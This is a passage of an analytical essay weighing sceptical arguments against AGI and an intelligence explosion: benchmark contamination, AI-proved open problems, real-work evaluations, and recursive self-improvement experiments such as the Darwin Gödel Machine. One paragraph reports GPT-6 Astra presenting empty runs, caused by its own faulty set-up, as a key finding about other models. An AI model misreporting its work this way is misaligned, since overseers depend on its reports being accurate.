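Evolution produced human minds with finite resources. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that this is awkward for anyone who thinks that minds are physical and that producing them is intractable unless P equals NP. They must accept either that P equals NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, which we notice only because we are the result. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the standard view that P does not equal NP than believe in such a coincidence. A less drastic response is to doubt that producing minds is intractable.

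Van Rooij and colleagues mention evolution only in passing, when they list "claims of evolvability" among the things that complexity theory can help assess. They could fairly reply that evolution never solved Dr. Ingenia's problem, because it had no examples of human behaviour to copy. It kept whatever survived and built on that. Gyges gives the example of the proteins that let us see red and green. They are about 96 per cent alike, so getting from one to the other took far less change than making a new protein from scratch.

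Evolution is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it counts against the paper's broader conclusion that remaking human-level minds is intractable. Because evolution took billions of years, it gives little idea of how long engineers would need.

Children are a closer match to Dr. Ingenia. They learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, largely from examples of what those people do. Their evolved brains give them a very good inductive bias, and they can ask questions and try things out. But the authors accept that thinking is computation, so they should also accept that some computable method learns human-like behaviour from a feasible amount of experience. The theorem can be true only because it requires a method to handle all the other distributions too.

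Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to machines that learn to behave like people. In the formula for AI-by-Learning, a program succeeds when it does something a person might do, so a correct mathematical proof that no person would have found counts as a failure. Developers already train models partly by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, whether or not a person would have given them. A superintelligence would often have to do things that no person could, and a proof that machines can't learn to imitate people would not rule that out.

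## Whether high test scores show general ability

Van Rooij and colleagues expect rigorous tests to expose today's AI systems as decoys. Developers publish each new model's scores on a range of benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. The scores keep rising, and many people take this as a sign that AGI is getting closer. Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2026 paper that the increase largely reflects how good developers have become at improving benchmark results.

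### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A test score is evidence of general ability only if it predicts how the model would do on problems that nobody prepared it for. Models are trained on much of the public web, which includes the questions and answers to many benchmarks. A model's training data may therefore have contained the answers to the test, a problem researchers call contamination.

Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Each problem is a real bug that programmers have already fixed. The model gets a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and writes its own fix. It succeeds if the repaired code passes automatic tests that the model never sees.

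By February 2026 the best model was solving 80.9 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. That month OpenAI, which had compiled the set, stopped using it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had picked out 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers had reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems. The most common flaw was that the tests required a detail the problem description never mentioned. In one case a correct repair failed unless it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that a programmer had little reason to choose.

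OpenAI also had one model question three others, each from a different company, about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's reference number.

Flawed problems lower a model's score, while leaks raise it. About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set, are flawed, so a model without leaked information could hardly score above 84 per cent, however good it was. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. Leaks may also have helped with the fair problems, but nobody knows by how much.

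Landgrebe and Smith compare these scores with those on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to limit contamination. Leading models at first scored about 23 per cent on it, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older one. They acknowledge that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination can't explain the whole gap.

Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. In an experiment that Landgrebe and Smith cite, Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in each question, and some commercial models could guess the hidden option. Someone who knows chemistry can supply a missing right answer, but it is hard to see how anyone could supply a particular wrong one without having seen the test.

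### When the measure becomes the target

Even a benchmark whose questions haven't leaked can become a poor measure of ability once developers try to raise their scores on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tended to collapse when governments used them to control the economy. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, now known as Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

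On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors send a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Landgrebe and Smith report a finding that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score up or down by about ten points (a standard deviation of ten). The highest score will then be about 15 points above that version's true level on average.

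Landgrebe and Smith connect this with distribution shift, since a high score can't show how a model will do when the problems change. They are right, but the same is true of every exam people take. We trust a driving test because most people who pass it go on to drive safely on other roads. For a machine, somebody has to check whether a high score also predicts good performance on new problems.

They acknowledge that the audits do not "by themselves supply an empirical case against" the possibility of AGI. They also accept that models continue to improve on tests that resist contamination, though more modestly. But they expect tests built from constantly renewed material to confirm their prediction that machines fail on what was absent from their training, and they think one experiment has already made this obvious.

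### The Illusion of Thinking

The experiment comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves:

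M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Seven disks take 127 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take more than a million.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Telling them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

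Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author, attacked the design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Some of the puzzles involved moving pairs of people across a river. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, these puzzles have no solution, yet the researchers had counted them as failures. Lawsen also argued that the full list of moves for a tall tower of disks is longer than any answer a model can give. When he asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models did well.

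The first objection is decisive, but only for the unsolvable river crossings. The second explains the failures only on the tallest towers, because the list of moves for eight or ten disks is short enough to fit within the models' output limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Given solvable river crossings, the models succeeded with more than a hundred pairs, but they still began to fail on towers of about eight disks.

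Occasional errors may explain part of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, its chance of success is 0.999 raised to the number of moves. That is 88 per cent for seven disks, 36 per cent for ten and under 2 per cent for twelve. The score drops sharply even though the model is just as reliable at each step. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less working, which is the most interesting of Apple's findings.

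System design can eliminate careless errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model choose one move at a time, with repeated votes on each move, and it completed the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. They had supplied the strategy and divided up the task themselves, so their system was more reliable than clever. But today's agents write and run their own programs, and a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi takes only a few lines.

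The experiment was a strange choice of evidence for Landgrebe and Smith. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so its solution must appear in the training data thousands of times. Failing at it shows that a model can be bad at carrying out a long procedure it has read about, which is a different weakness from being unable to cope with anything new.

### Problems that nobody had solved

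The best way to rule out leaked answers is to test AI systems on unsolved problems. In 2026, AI systems began to solve such problems in large numbers.

The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all the function's non-trivial zeros should lie on a single line, and that if they do, we have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes below x can be from its expected value. Ignoring smaller factors, that bound is about x^(1/2). In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker bound of about x^(7/8). For primes below 10²⁴, the weaker bound allows an error of around 10²¹, and the Riemann hypothesis would reduce this to around 10¹².

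Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, which he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four machine checks of the code, none of which found an error. One used a second checker that other programmers had written independently. A Lean proof could still be a proof of the wrong theorem, so Rubinstein also explains why the formal statements match the hypothesis. His account of the argument for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still unfinished.

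Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many steps certain calculations need. For a two-by-two grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of many more products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a twenty-by-twenty grid. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps for a grid that size. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

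A large number of solved problems is harder to attribute to luck, or to the ideas of the mathematicians involved, than a single spectacular result is. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Of the 95 problems in the top 300 that were solved in 2026, people solved seven without AI, according to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

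These are counts of successes, but a fair test also needs the failures. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report both for OpenAI's October release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372, counting 63 per cent of these as full solutions. By that count, the model fully solved roughly 6 per cent of the problems it tried, typically with about three hours of computing for each result. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 42 per cent came with complete Lean versions. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases.

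A sceptic can still say that the techniques were in the training data, and some of them were. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart, yet he called the solutions "deeply creative". Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, found an unfamiliar technique in the machine's proof of it. In a message quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she described "a completely new bizarre code" that was neither of the two specialists normally use. Human mathematicians also build on techniques they have read about, so if doing this counts as familiarity with the test, the same objection applies to them.

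Goodhart's law also matters little here, because a developer who aims to prove the Riemann hypothesis is pursuing the result itself rather than a proxy for it. But mathematics suits machines unusually well, because its problems are stated exactly and a computer can check the answers. The proofs show that AI can go far beyond its training material in one field, but they don't show how well it does where the goal is vague and only a person can judge the result.

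### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index directly tests whether AI agents can do freelance work. Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, collected 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and people compare its work with the freelancer's. Rachyl Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

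In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5 per cent. In 45.6 per cent of the failures the work was below a professional standard, and in 35.7 per cent it was incomplete or malformed. Some agents submitted empty folders or videos that ended early. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported success rates of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

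Some of this rise may come from how the index is scored. A project that is nearly good enough scores nothing, so a moderate improvement on all projects can make many of them acceptable at once. Even so, an agent whose work clients would accept in two cases out of five is doing something other than recalling answers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models a stricter test based on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models attempted tasks the staff do regularly, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Staff marked the results against a list of everything they would expect from an employee. Only a score of 100 per cent means Epoch could hand the task over, because a manager would send back anything less. In October the two best models averaged 65 per cent.

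In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported this result as a key finding about those models' abilities. A competent researcher would have wondered whether the set-up had caused the empty runs.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the staff standard on any task. This result sounds worse than it is, because Epoch had earlier removed a basic charting task once a model could usually do it on the first try. If testers remove the tasks that models have mastered, the models will always fail the ones that remain.

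Another of Hong's results better supports the sceptics. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, but Fable averaged 82 per cent on the staff tasks and Astra 65, so the benchmarks largely fail to measure what separates the two models at work. Hong and colleagues had found that models do better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that require judgement, and clearly defined tasks are the easiest to turn into benchmarks.

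### How the impossibility arguments fare

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar material has failed in mathematics. Roli and colleagues' view that no algorithm can have mathematical insight has also failed, at least if insight means whatever it takes to find a hard proof. Van Rooij and colleagues' word "decoys" no longer fits the best AI systems, since having a panel compare the systems' work with a professional's is a fairly rigorous test.

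The broader argument from complexity is weaker than it was in 2022 but still stands. Freelance work belongs to the messy human world that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, and if complexity kept machines out of it, the success rate should not have risen sixteenfold in thirteen months. They could answer that each project is a small task that somebody else has already defined. Epoch's results give this answer some support and also fit what Dreyfus and Denning argued about know-how, since the models were poor at identifying which finding matters or when a chart is too crowded. But Fable's average rose from 65 per cent to 82 between the October and November reports, with a new version of the model. If the two rounds are comparable, the weakness doesn't look permanent.

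These results don't affect Searle's argument, because it isn't about performance, and they don't affect Lucas's and Penrose's arguments either. Partial successes, however many, can't refute outright the claim that no machine will *ever* reach AGI, nor could failures establish it.

The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to scepticism about imminent superintelligence. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he concedes that even the sceptics with the strongest arguments dispute only how fast and how far AI will go. They accept the direction of progress, including the expectation that AI systems will increasingly help build better ones.

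## Whether programs can keep making better programs, and how far

An intelligence explosion would require AI systems to make better AI systems many times in a row. Some critics think that even one such step is impossible without outside help, because a program can't put more into its successor than it already contains. Others accept that programs can improve themselves but expect them to stop improving not far above human intelligence.

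### Getting out more than went in

The first objection relies on a measure of information from the 1960s. The algorithmic information in a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros contain very little, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly contain about a million bits, because the shortest way to produce them is to list them.

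If a program p prints y when given the input x, then p and x together are a recipe for y. So, for some small constant c,

K(y) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c

The output y may itself be a program. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists this among the possible obstacles to self-improvement, along with a calculation by Matt Mahoney about a program that repeatedly rewrites itself with no outside input. Anyone who has the first version can obtain the nth by running the program and counting the rewrites, so the nth contains at most about log₂ n bits more information than the first. After a billion rewrites, the gain is at most about 30 bits.

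The mathematics is correct, but greater ability doesn't require more information in this sense. The results of a million coin tosses contain more algorithmic information than some strong chess programs, but that information doesn't provide any ability to play chess. A short program can also be extremely capable if it has enough time. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program not much longer could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end, though in practice it would never finish. A useful chess program has to find good moves quickly, and K doesn't measure speed.

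DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, started in 2017 with the rules of chess, a learning program and no examples of good play. Its first moves were close to random. It then played millions of games against itself and adjusted its network to favour the moves that had worked. Within hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. Apart from the random choices made during training, the finished player contains hardly more algorithmic information than DeepMind's original code.

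Eric Holloway makes a similar objection in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* He argues that unlimited self-improvement is impossible because of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data can't increase the information they carry about something else. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept the inequality but point out that it settles little. Suppose that one of 1,024 boxes contains a coin. The contents of the boxes determine the coin's position, which is 10 bits of information, but someone who has opened half of them has learned only 5.5 bits on average. Opening more boxes tells us more without adding any information to them. Similarly, a program can learn more from fixed data by computing for longer.

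Mahoney's limit applies only to a program isolated from the rest of the world. A program that interacts with the world can take in new information. Evolution does this, because animals' surroundings affect which of them survive and therefore which genes the next generation inherits. Evolution also shows that a maker can be less intelligent than what it makes, since natural selection has no intelligence.

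### Bringsjord's classes of machine

Bringsjord, a logician and computer scientist, gave the objection another form in his commentary on Chalmers. Call the machines equivalent to a Turing machine M2, and those that can compute more M3. A machine that could carry out infinitely many steps in a finite time would belong to M3. It could solve the halting problem by running any program to the end of time and checking whether it had stopped. The argument is roughly:

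1. An AI on an ordinary computer belongs to M2.
2. An M2 machine can never create an M3 machine.
3. A superintelligence would have to belong to M3.
4. So a series of AIs that starts on ordinary computers never reaches superintelligence.

The third premise is the weakest because, as Chalmers replied, an M2 machine may be able to be far more intelligent than Einstein. Chalmers also questions the second premise. The theory of computation shows only that an M2 machine can't produce an M3 machine from its own digital resources. If nature contains processes that no computer can imitate, an ordinary computer could instruct equipment to build an M3 machine that uses them.

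Like Penrose, Bringsjord thinks people can do more than any ordinary computer, so AI could never even catch up with us. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this.

Yampolskiy offers a similar argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. By that standard, AlphaZero could already play championship chess before its first game. If we define "can" this way, self-improvement means turning an ability a program has only in principle into one it can use, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

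### Proving that a successor is better

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a very cautious form of self-improvement in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known of its surroundings, and the score it is meant to raise. One part of its code searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it would raise the expected score, and the machine switches when it finds both. The proof must also show that switching now is better than continuing to search, which keeps the machine from accepting a small gain when a larger one can be expected. Schmidhuber's later overview, *2006* (2007), allows for rewrites that destroy even the proof-searching code.

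Proofs of this kind are very hard to find. Nobody can deduce even that a programming assistant would benefit from a tool for running tests, because a tool designed for one set-up can confuse an assistant that works in another.

There is a deeper problem when the successor also reasons. Suppose that a machine does only what it can prove safe, and wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same policy with the same axioms. It can't check in advance everything the successor will do. It would have to prove, for every statement X about safety, that

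if these axioms prove X, then X is true

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove the statement "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. A system that could prove this statement for every X could therefore prove anything, including that 0 = 1.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves the line above for some X, and we add "X is false" as an axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that the original axioms don't prove X, which amounts to proving its own consistency. So it must be inconsistent, which means "X is false" contradicts the original axioms. The original axioms therefore already prove X.

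A machine can prove that a successor with weaker axioms is trustworthy, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. This problem is usually called the Löbian obstacle (LessWrong, *tiling agents*). In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties agents would preserve when they modify themselves, and has some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility.

The obstacle matters a great deal to anyone who wants a guarantee that self-improving machines will stay safe. But a machine can still adopt a successor on good evidence without a guarantee, just as a hospital can hire a surgeon that way. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program is intelligent. But he notes that designers can avoid this difficulty because they only have to judge programs they wrote for a purpose.

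### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that tests its rewrites instead of proving them. It began with one programming agent, which consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some code that let the model run commands and edit files. In each round the system did the following:

1. It chose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
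2. The parent studied records of its own attempts at programming problems and proposed one new feature for itself.
3. It wrote that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempted 10 problems. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and went on to harder testing, with up to 200 problems for the most promising agents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools. They had also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, including in tests with other models and on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages.

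| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, original model | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, after evolving on Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |

Leaked answers can't easily explain the gains, because the first and last agents used the same model. The changes also helped with other models and other problems, so they weren't just tricks for passing one test.

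A comparison run matters more for the explosion argument. The first agent made all the modifications in this run, however good the later agents became, and the gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the better agents were also better at making improvements, which is what recursive self-improvement requires. In another run, each agent built only on the latest version, and a bad change made later progress harder. The full system's archive let it go back to an older agent or carry on through a temporary dip in performance.

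But the agents improved the code around a language model that never changed, and they couldn't alter the rules for choosing parents. One run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept producing gains. The experiment refutes the claim that a program can't make a better one, but its 80 rounds don't show how far the process could go.

Later systems have removed some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports gains in more than one field. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, takes account of how productive an agent's line of descendants is. This is sensible because the agent that scores best today may not be the best one to build on.

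### When models learn from themselves

A language model could also try to improve by writing the training data for its successor. Zenil and colleagues show why this achieves nothing by itself. Let Q be the probabilities the old model gives to different texts, and R those of the new model. If the new model trains on the old one's output, its expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how varied the old model's output is and does not depend on the new model. D(Q‖R) measures the mismatch between the two models. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible new model is an exact copy of the old one.

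In practice the copy is usually worse, because the training sample is finite. If an expression makes up one in a thousand of the old model's phrases, about nine in ten samples of a hundred phrases will not include it, and a model that learns only from one of those samples will never use it. In a simple version of this process with a sample of size N, each generation loses on average 1/N of its remaining diversity. With N at 100, about 37 per cent is left after a hundred generations and less than 1 per cent after five hundred. Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse.

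A little outside data can prevent it. Suppose each generation learns from a mixture of real data and the previous model's output, with no sampling errors. The share of real data can then fall towards zero without harm, provided it doesn't fall too fast. If it falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original model's errors still shrink towards zero. If it falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains for ever.

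Besides real data, another remedy is a test of success that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. AlphaZero generated all its own games, but the rules of chess determined who had won. A proof checker can reject a model's bad proofs however confident the model is, and a program that rewrites code can measure whether the new version runs faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked because it had this kind of test.

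Zenil and colleagues accept all this. In their title, they deny that self-improvement and the singularity are near "without symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing what follows from them. A neural network that does this meets their condition. They say that frontier developers have adopted such methods, and that Fable and Astra are no longer purely statistical language models. Their argument therefore rules out an intelligence explosion driven only by models imitating their own output, and the leading companies don't train their models that way.

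They also tested how well 26 language models predict digit sequences produced by simple programs. An ideal predictor would consider every program that fits the digits so far and give more weight to shorter ones. For comparison, they used a crude method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. After 24 symbols, even the best model had given the actual sequence only about 1/23 of the probability that the crude method had. This is good evidence that these models, which had at most 35 billion parameters, are far from ideal predictors. But people are also far from ideal, and a superintelligence only has to be much better than people.

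An intelligence explosion would need good ways to check whether each new program is better in every field that matters, including fields where nobody has defined success. A scientist studying an unfamiliar process, for example, has to decide what to measure and which results are artefacts of the instruments. Yampolskiy adds that a change may make a program better at chess but worse at poker, and that we have no established way to test for intelligence above our own. He also worries that harmless-looking errors could build up over many generations until the program fails.

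These difficulties are serious, but judging a result is often easier than producing it. A weak chess player can see which grandmaster won, and a company that doesn't understand a new battery's chemistry can still tell whether it lasts longer. Self-improvement should therefore be fastest in mathematics and programming, and slower where the only check is someone's judgement.

### Walsh's case against a runaway

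Walsh gives six reasons to doubt that machines will improve at a runaway pace, and Yampolskiy answered all six in 2017. Walsh's argument from diminishing returns depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Walsh argues that speed isn't intelligence, using Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but still can't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game. This is hard to believe, but the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on it, because that argument is about machines that can already do AI research. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster will get more done.

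Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point. We might be clever enough to build a machine as clever as we are, yet that machine might not be clever enough to start runaway self-improvement. Yampolskiy answers that the human level is special because a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever a Turing machine can. But so could a laptop with unlimited memory, and it is nowhere near human intelligence. A better answer is that people do AI research now, so machines that match them could greatly enlarge the research workforce. This is a reason to expect faster progress at about that point, though not necessarily a runaway.

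Walsh considers his argument about "meta-intelligence" one of the strongest. He distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He wrote in 2016 that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that this hadn't improved their method of learning. People find it easier to learn a particular skill than to become better learners, and average IQ test scores have risen only slowly over a century. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research too, but concedes that the meta-intelligence argument is probably Walsh's strongest objection.

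His reply doesn't explain how machines would reach superintelligence. The systems of 2016 each did one kind of task, and none did AI research. But today's agents can write programs and run experiments on learning methods, so they are gaining some of the skills needed to improve AI. Unlike a person, who can't edit her own brain, an agent can edit its own code or help train a new model.

Walsh's last argument is that some problems are too hard even for faster computers. If a machine has to try every setting of a row of switches, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time. Walsh grants that rules of thumb often work well in practice, but says that for some problems even a superintelligence couldn't find a good approximate answer. He is right, but people face the same barriers, as they do with the halting problem. Yampolskiy adds that every level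 of difficulty has plenty of solvable problems.

### How high the ceiling is

Machines have already reached the limit of some abilities. Computers have solved draughts, so no player, however intelligent, could improve on their play. Walsh suspects that intelligence in general may have limits too. He gives Dunbar's number as an example of the kind of limit that can emerge in a complex system. It is an estimate, based on primate brain sizes, that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. But that limit depends on the size of our brains, and engineers can build larger machines.

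The known physical limits on computation are very high. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at that limit. Kurzweil estimated that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Even if each calculation meant erasing a thousand bits, a machine at the limit could do 350 times as many on the same power. A 200-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains, and signals in optical fibre travel more than a million times faster than signals in nerves.

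These figures limit calculation rather than intelligence. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, distinguishes the two in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). A speed explosion is a rapid increase in computing resources. Whether anyone would experience it as an intelligence explosion depends on what speeds up. If a simulated society and its whole world ran twice as fast, its members would notice nothing. Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper bound.

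It would be a strange coincidence if the upper limit on intelligence were close to the human level. Chalmers makes this point about evolution, which need not have produced more than a small part of what computation can do. Human brains also have constraints that a machine need not share, such as the size of the skull and the speed of nerves. This doesn't prove that the limit is far above us, but a sceptic who puts it just above the best humans needs to give a reason.

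### Specialists and settings

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel does give a reason, in a 2017 essay that he later revised for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no method of learning or search is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose a program sees the digits 0101 and has to guess the next one. Half of all possible continuations have 0 next and half have 1, so every method of guessing does equally well on average.

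Hoel doesn't rely on the theorems directly, because they give problems that never come up the same weight as those that do. He proposes a looser principle, that adapting a mind to some problems makes it worse at others. To be fitter than every other species in that species' own habitat, an organism would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Such a creature couldn't exist, even though we can define it, and Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence. He also thinks specialists would outcompete any general mind.

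The best reply comes from a reader, who commented on the essay that no-free-lunch theorems don't stop people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a limit beyond which any improvement in one ability makes another worse, but humans could be a long way from it. Software can also rearrange itself for each task. An agent that needs to play chess can run a chess program, and a large enough collection of specialized programs, with a way to choose between them, would count as a superintelligence.

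Hoel has since accepted that single systems do well at many tasks without the kind of switching he had described. He now expects AI about as general as human intelligence in his lifetime, but still considers true superintelligence impossible. His principle may rule out a mind that is perfect at everything, but not one that is much better than we are at nearly everything.

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its setting. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not know how to survive. Most people with exceptionally high IQs never achieve anything exceptional, because their circumstances limit what they can do. Our abilities also depend on language, books and tools that other people made. Chollet wrote that no individual has ever designed something more intelligent than themselves, and that civilisation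 has made such progress only through the work of many people over generations. He concluded that a single AI couldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

This is a strong argument against an isolated genius, but an AI could draw on the same civilisation we do, by reading our books, using our tools and working with our engineers. Bostrom points out in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that programs are so easy to copy that many human-level AIs might exist soon after the first. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do ten million years of work in one year. Chalmers thinks that growth in speed and numbers might bring us very close to superintelligence even if nobody could improve the underlying algorithms much. Some of the work would still have to wait for experiments in the outside world, which copying doesn't speed up.

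### An explosion without a single "intelligence"

Hoel also reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Whether intelligence "explodes" may therefore depend on how we measure it.

Chalmers shows that the argument can do without a general measure. It needs only two abilities, G and H, and three conditions:

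- Systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more G.
- People can create a system with more G than they have.
- Large enough increases in G bring increases in H, which is an ability we care about.

G might be skill at programming, and H skill at some kind of scientific reasoning. The link between them can be indirect, because a system with a lot of G needn't be good at H if it can build another system that is, just as AlphaZero's developers built a chess player far better than any of them. The objection from many dimensions therefore doesn't block the argument, but it means we have to check the third condition separately for each ability. Chalmers thinks the condition is more likely to hold for scientific ability than for happiness.

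## Whether improvement gets harder faster than machines get better

One of Walsh's reasons for doubting a runaway is that improvements to AI will become harder to find, which hardly anyone disputes. But better machines can also do more research, so a runaway depends on whether their research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

### Three ways to grow

Suppose something starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year. With linear growth, it keeps gaining 1 a year. With exponential growth, it doubles every year. In the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

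| Years needed to reach | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
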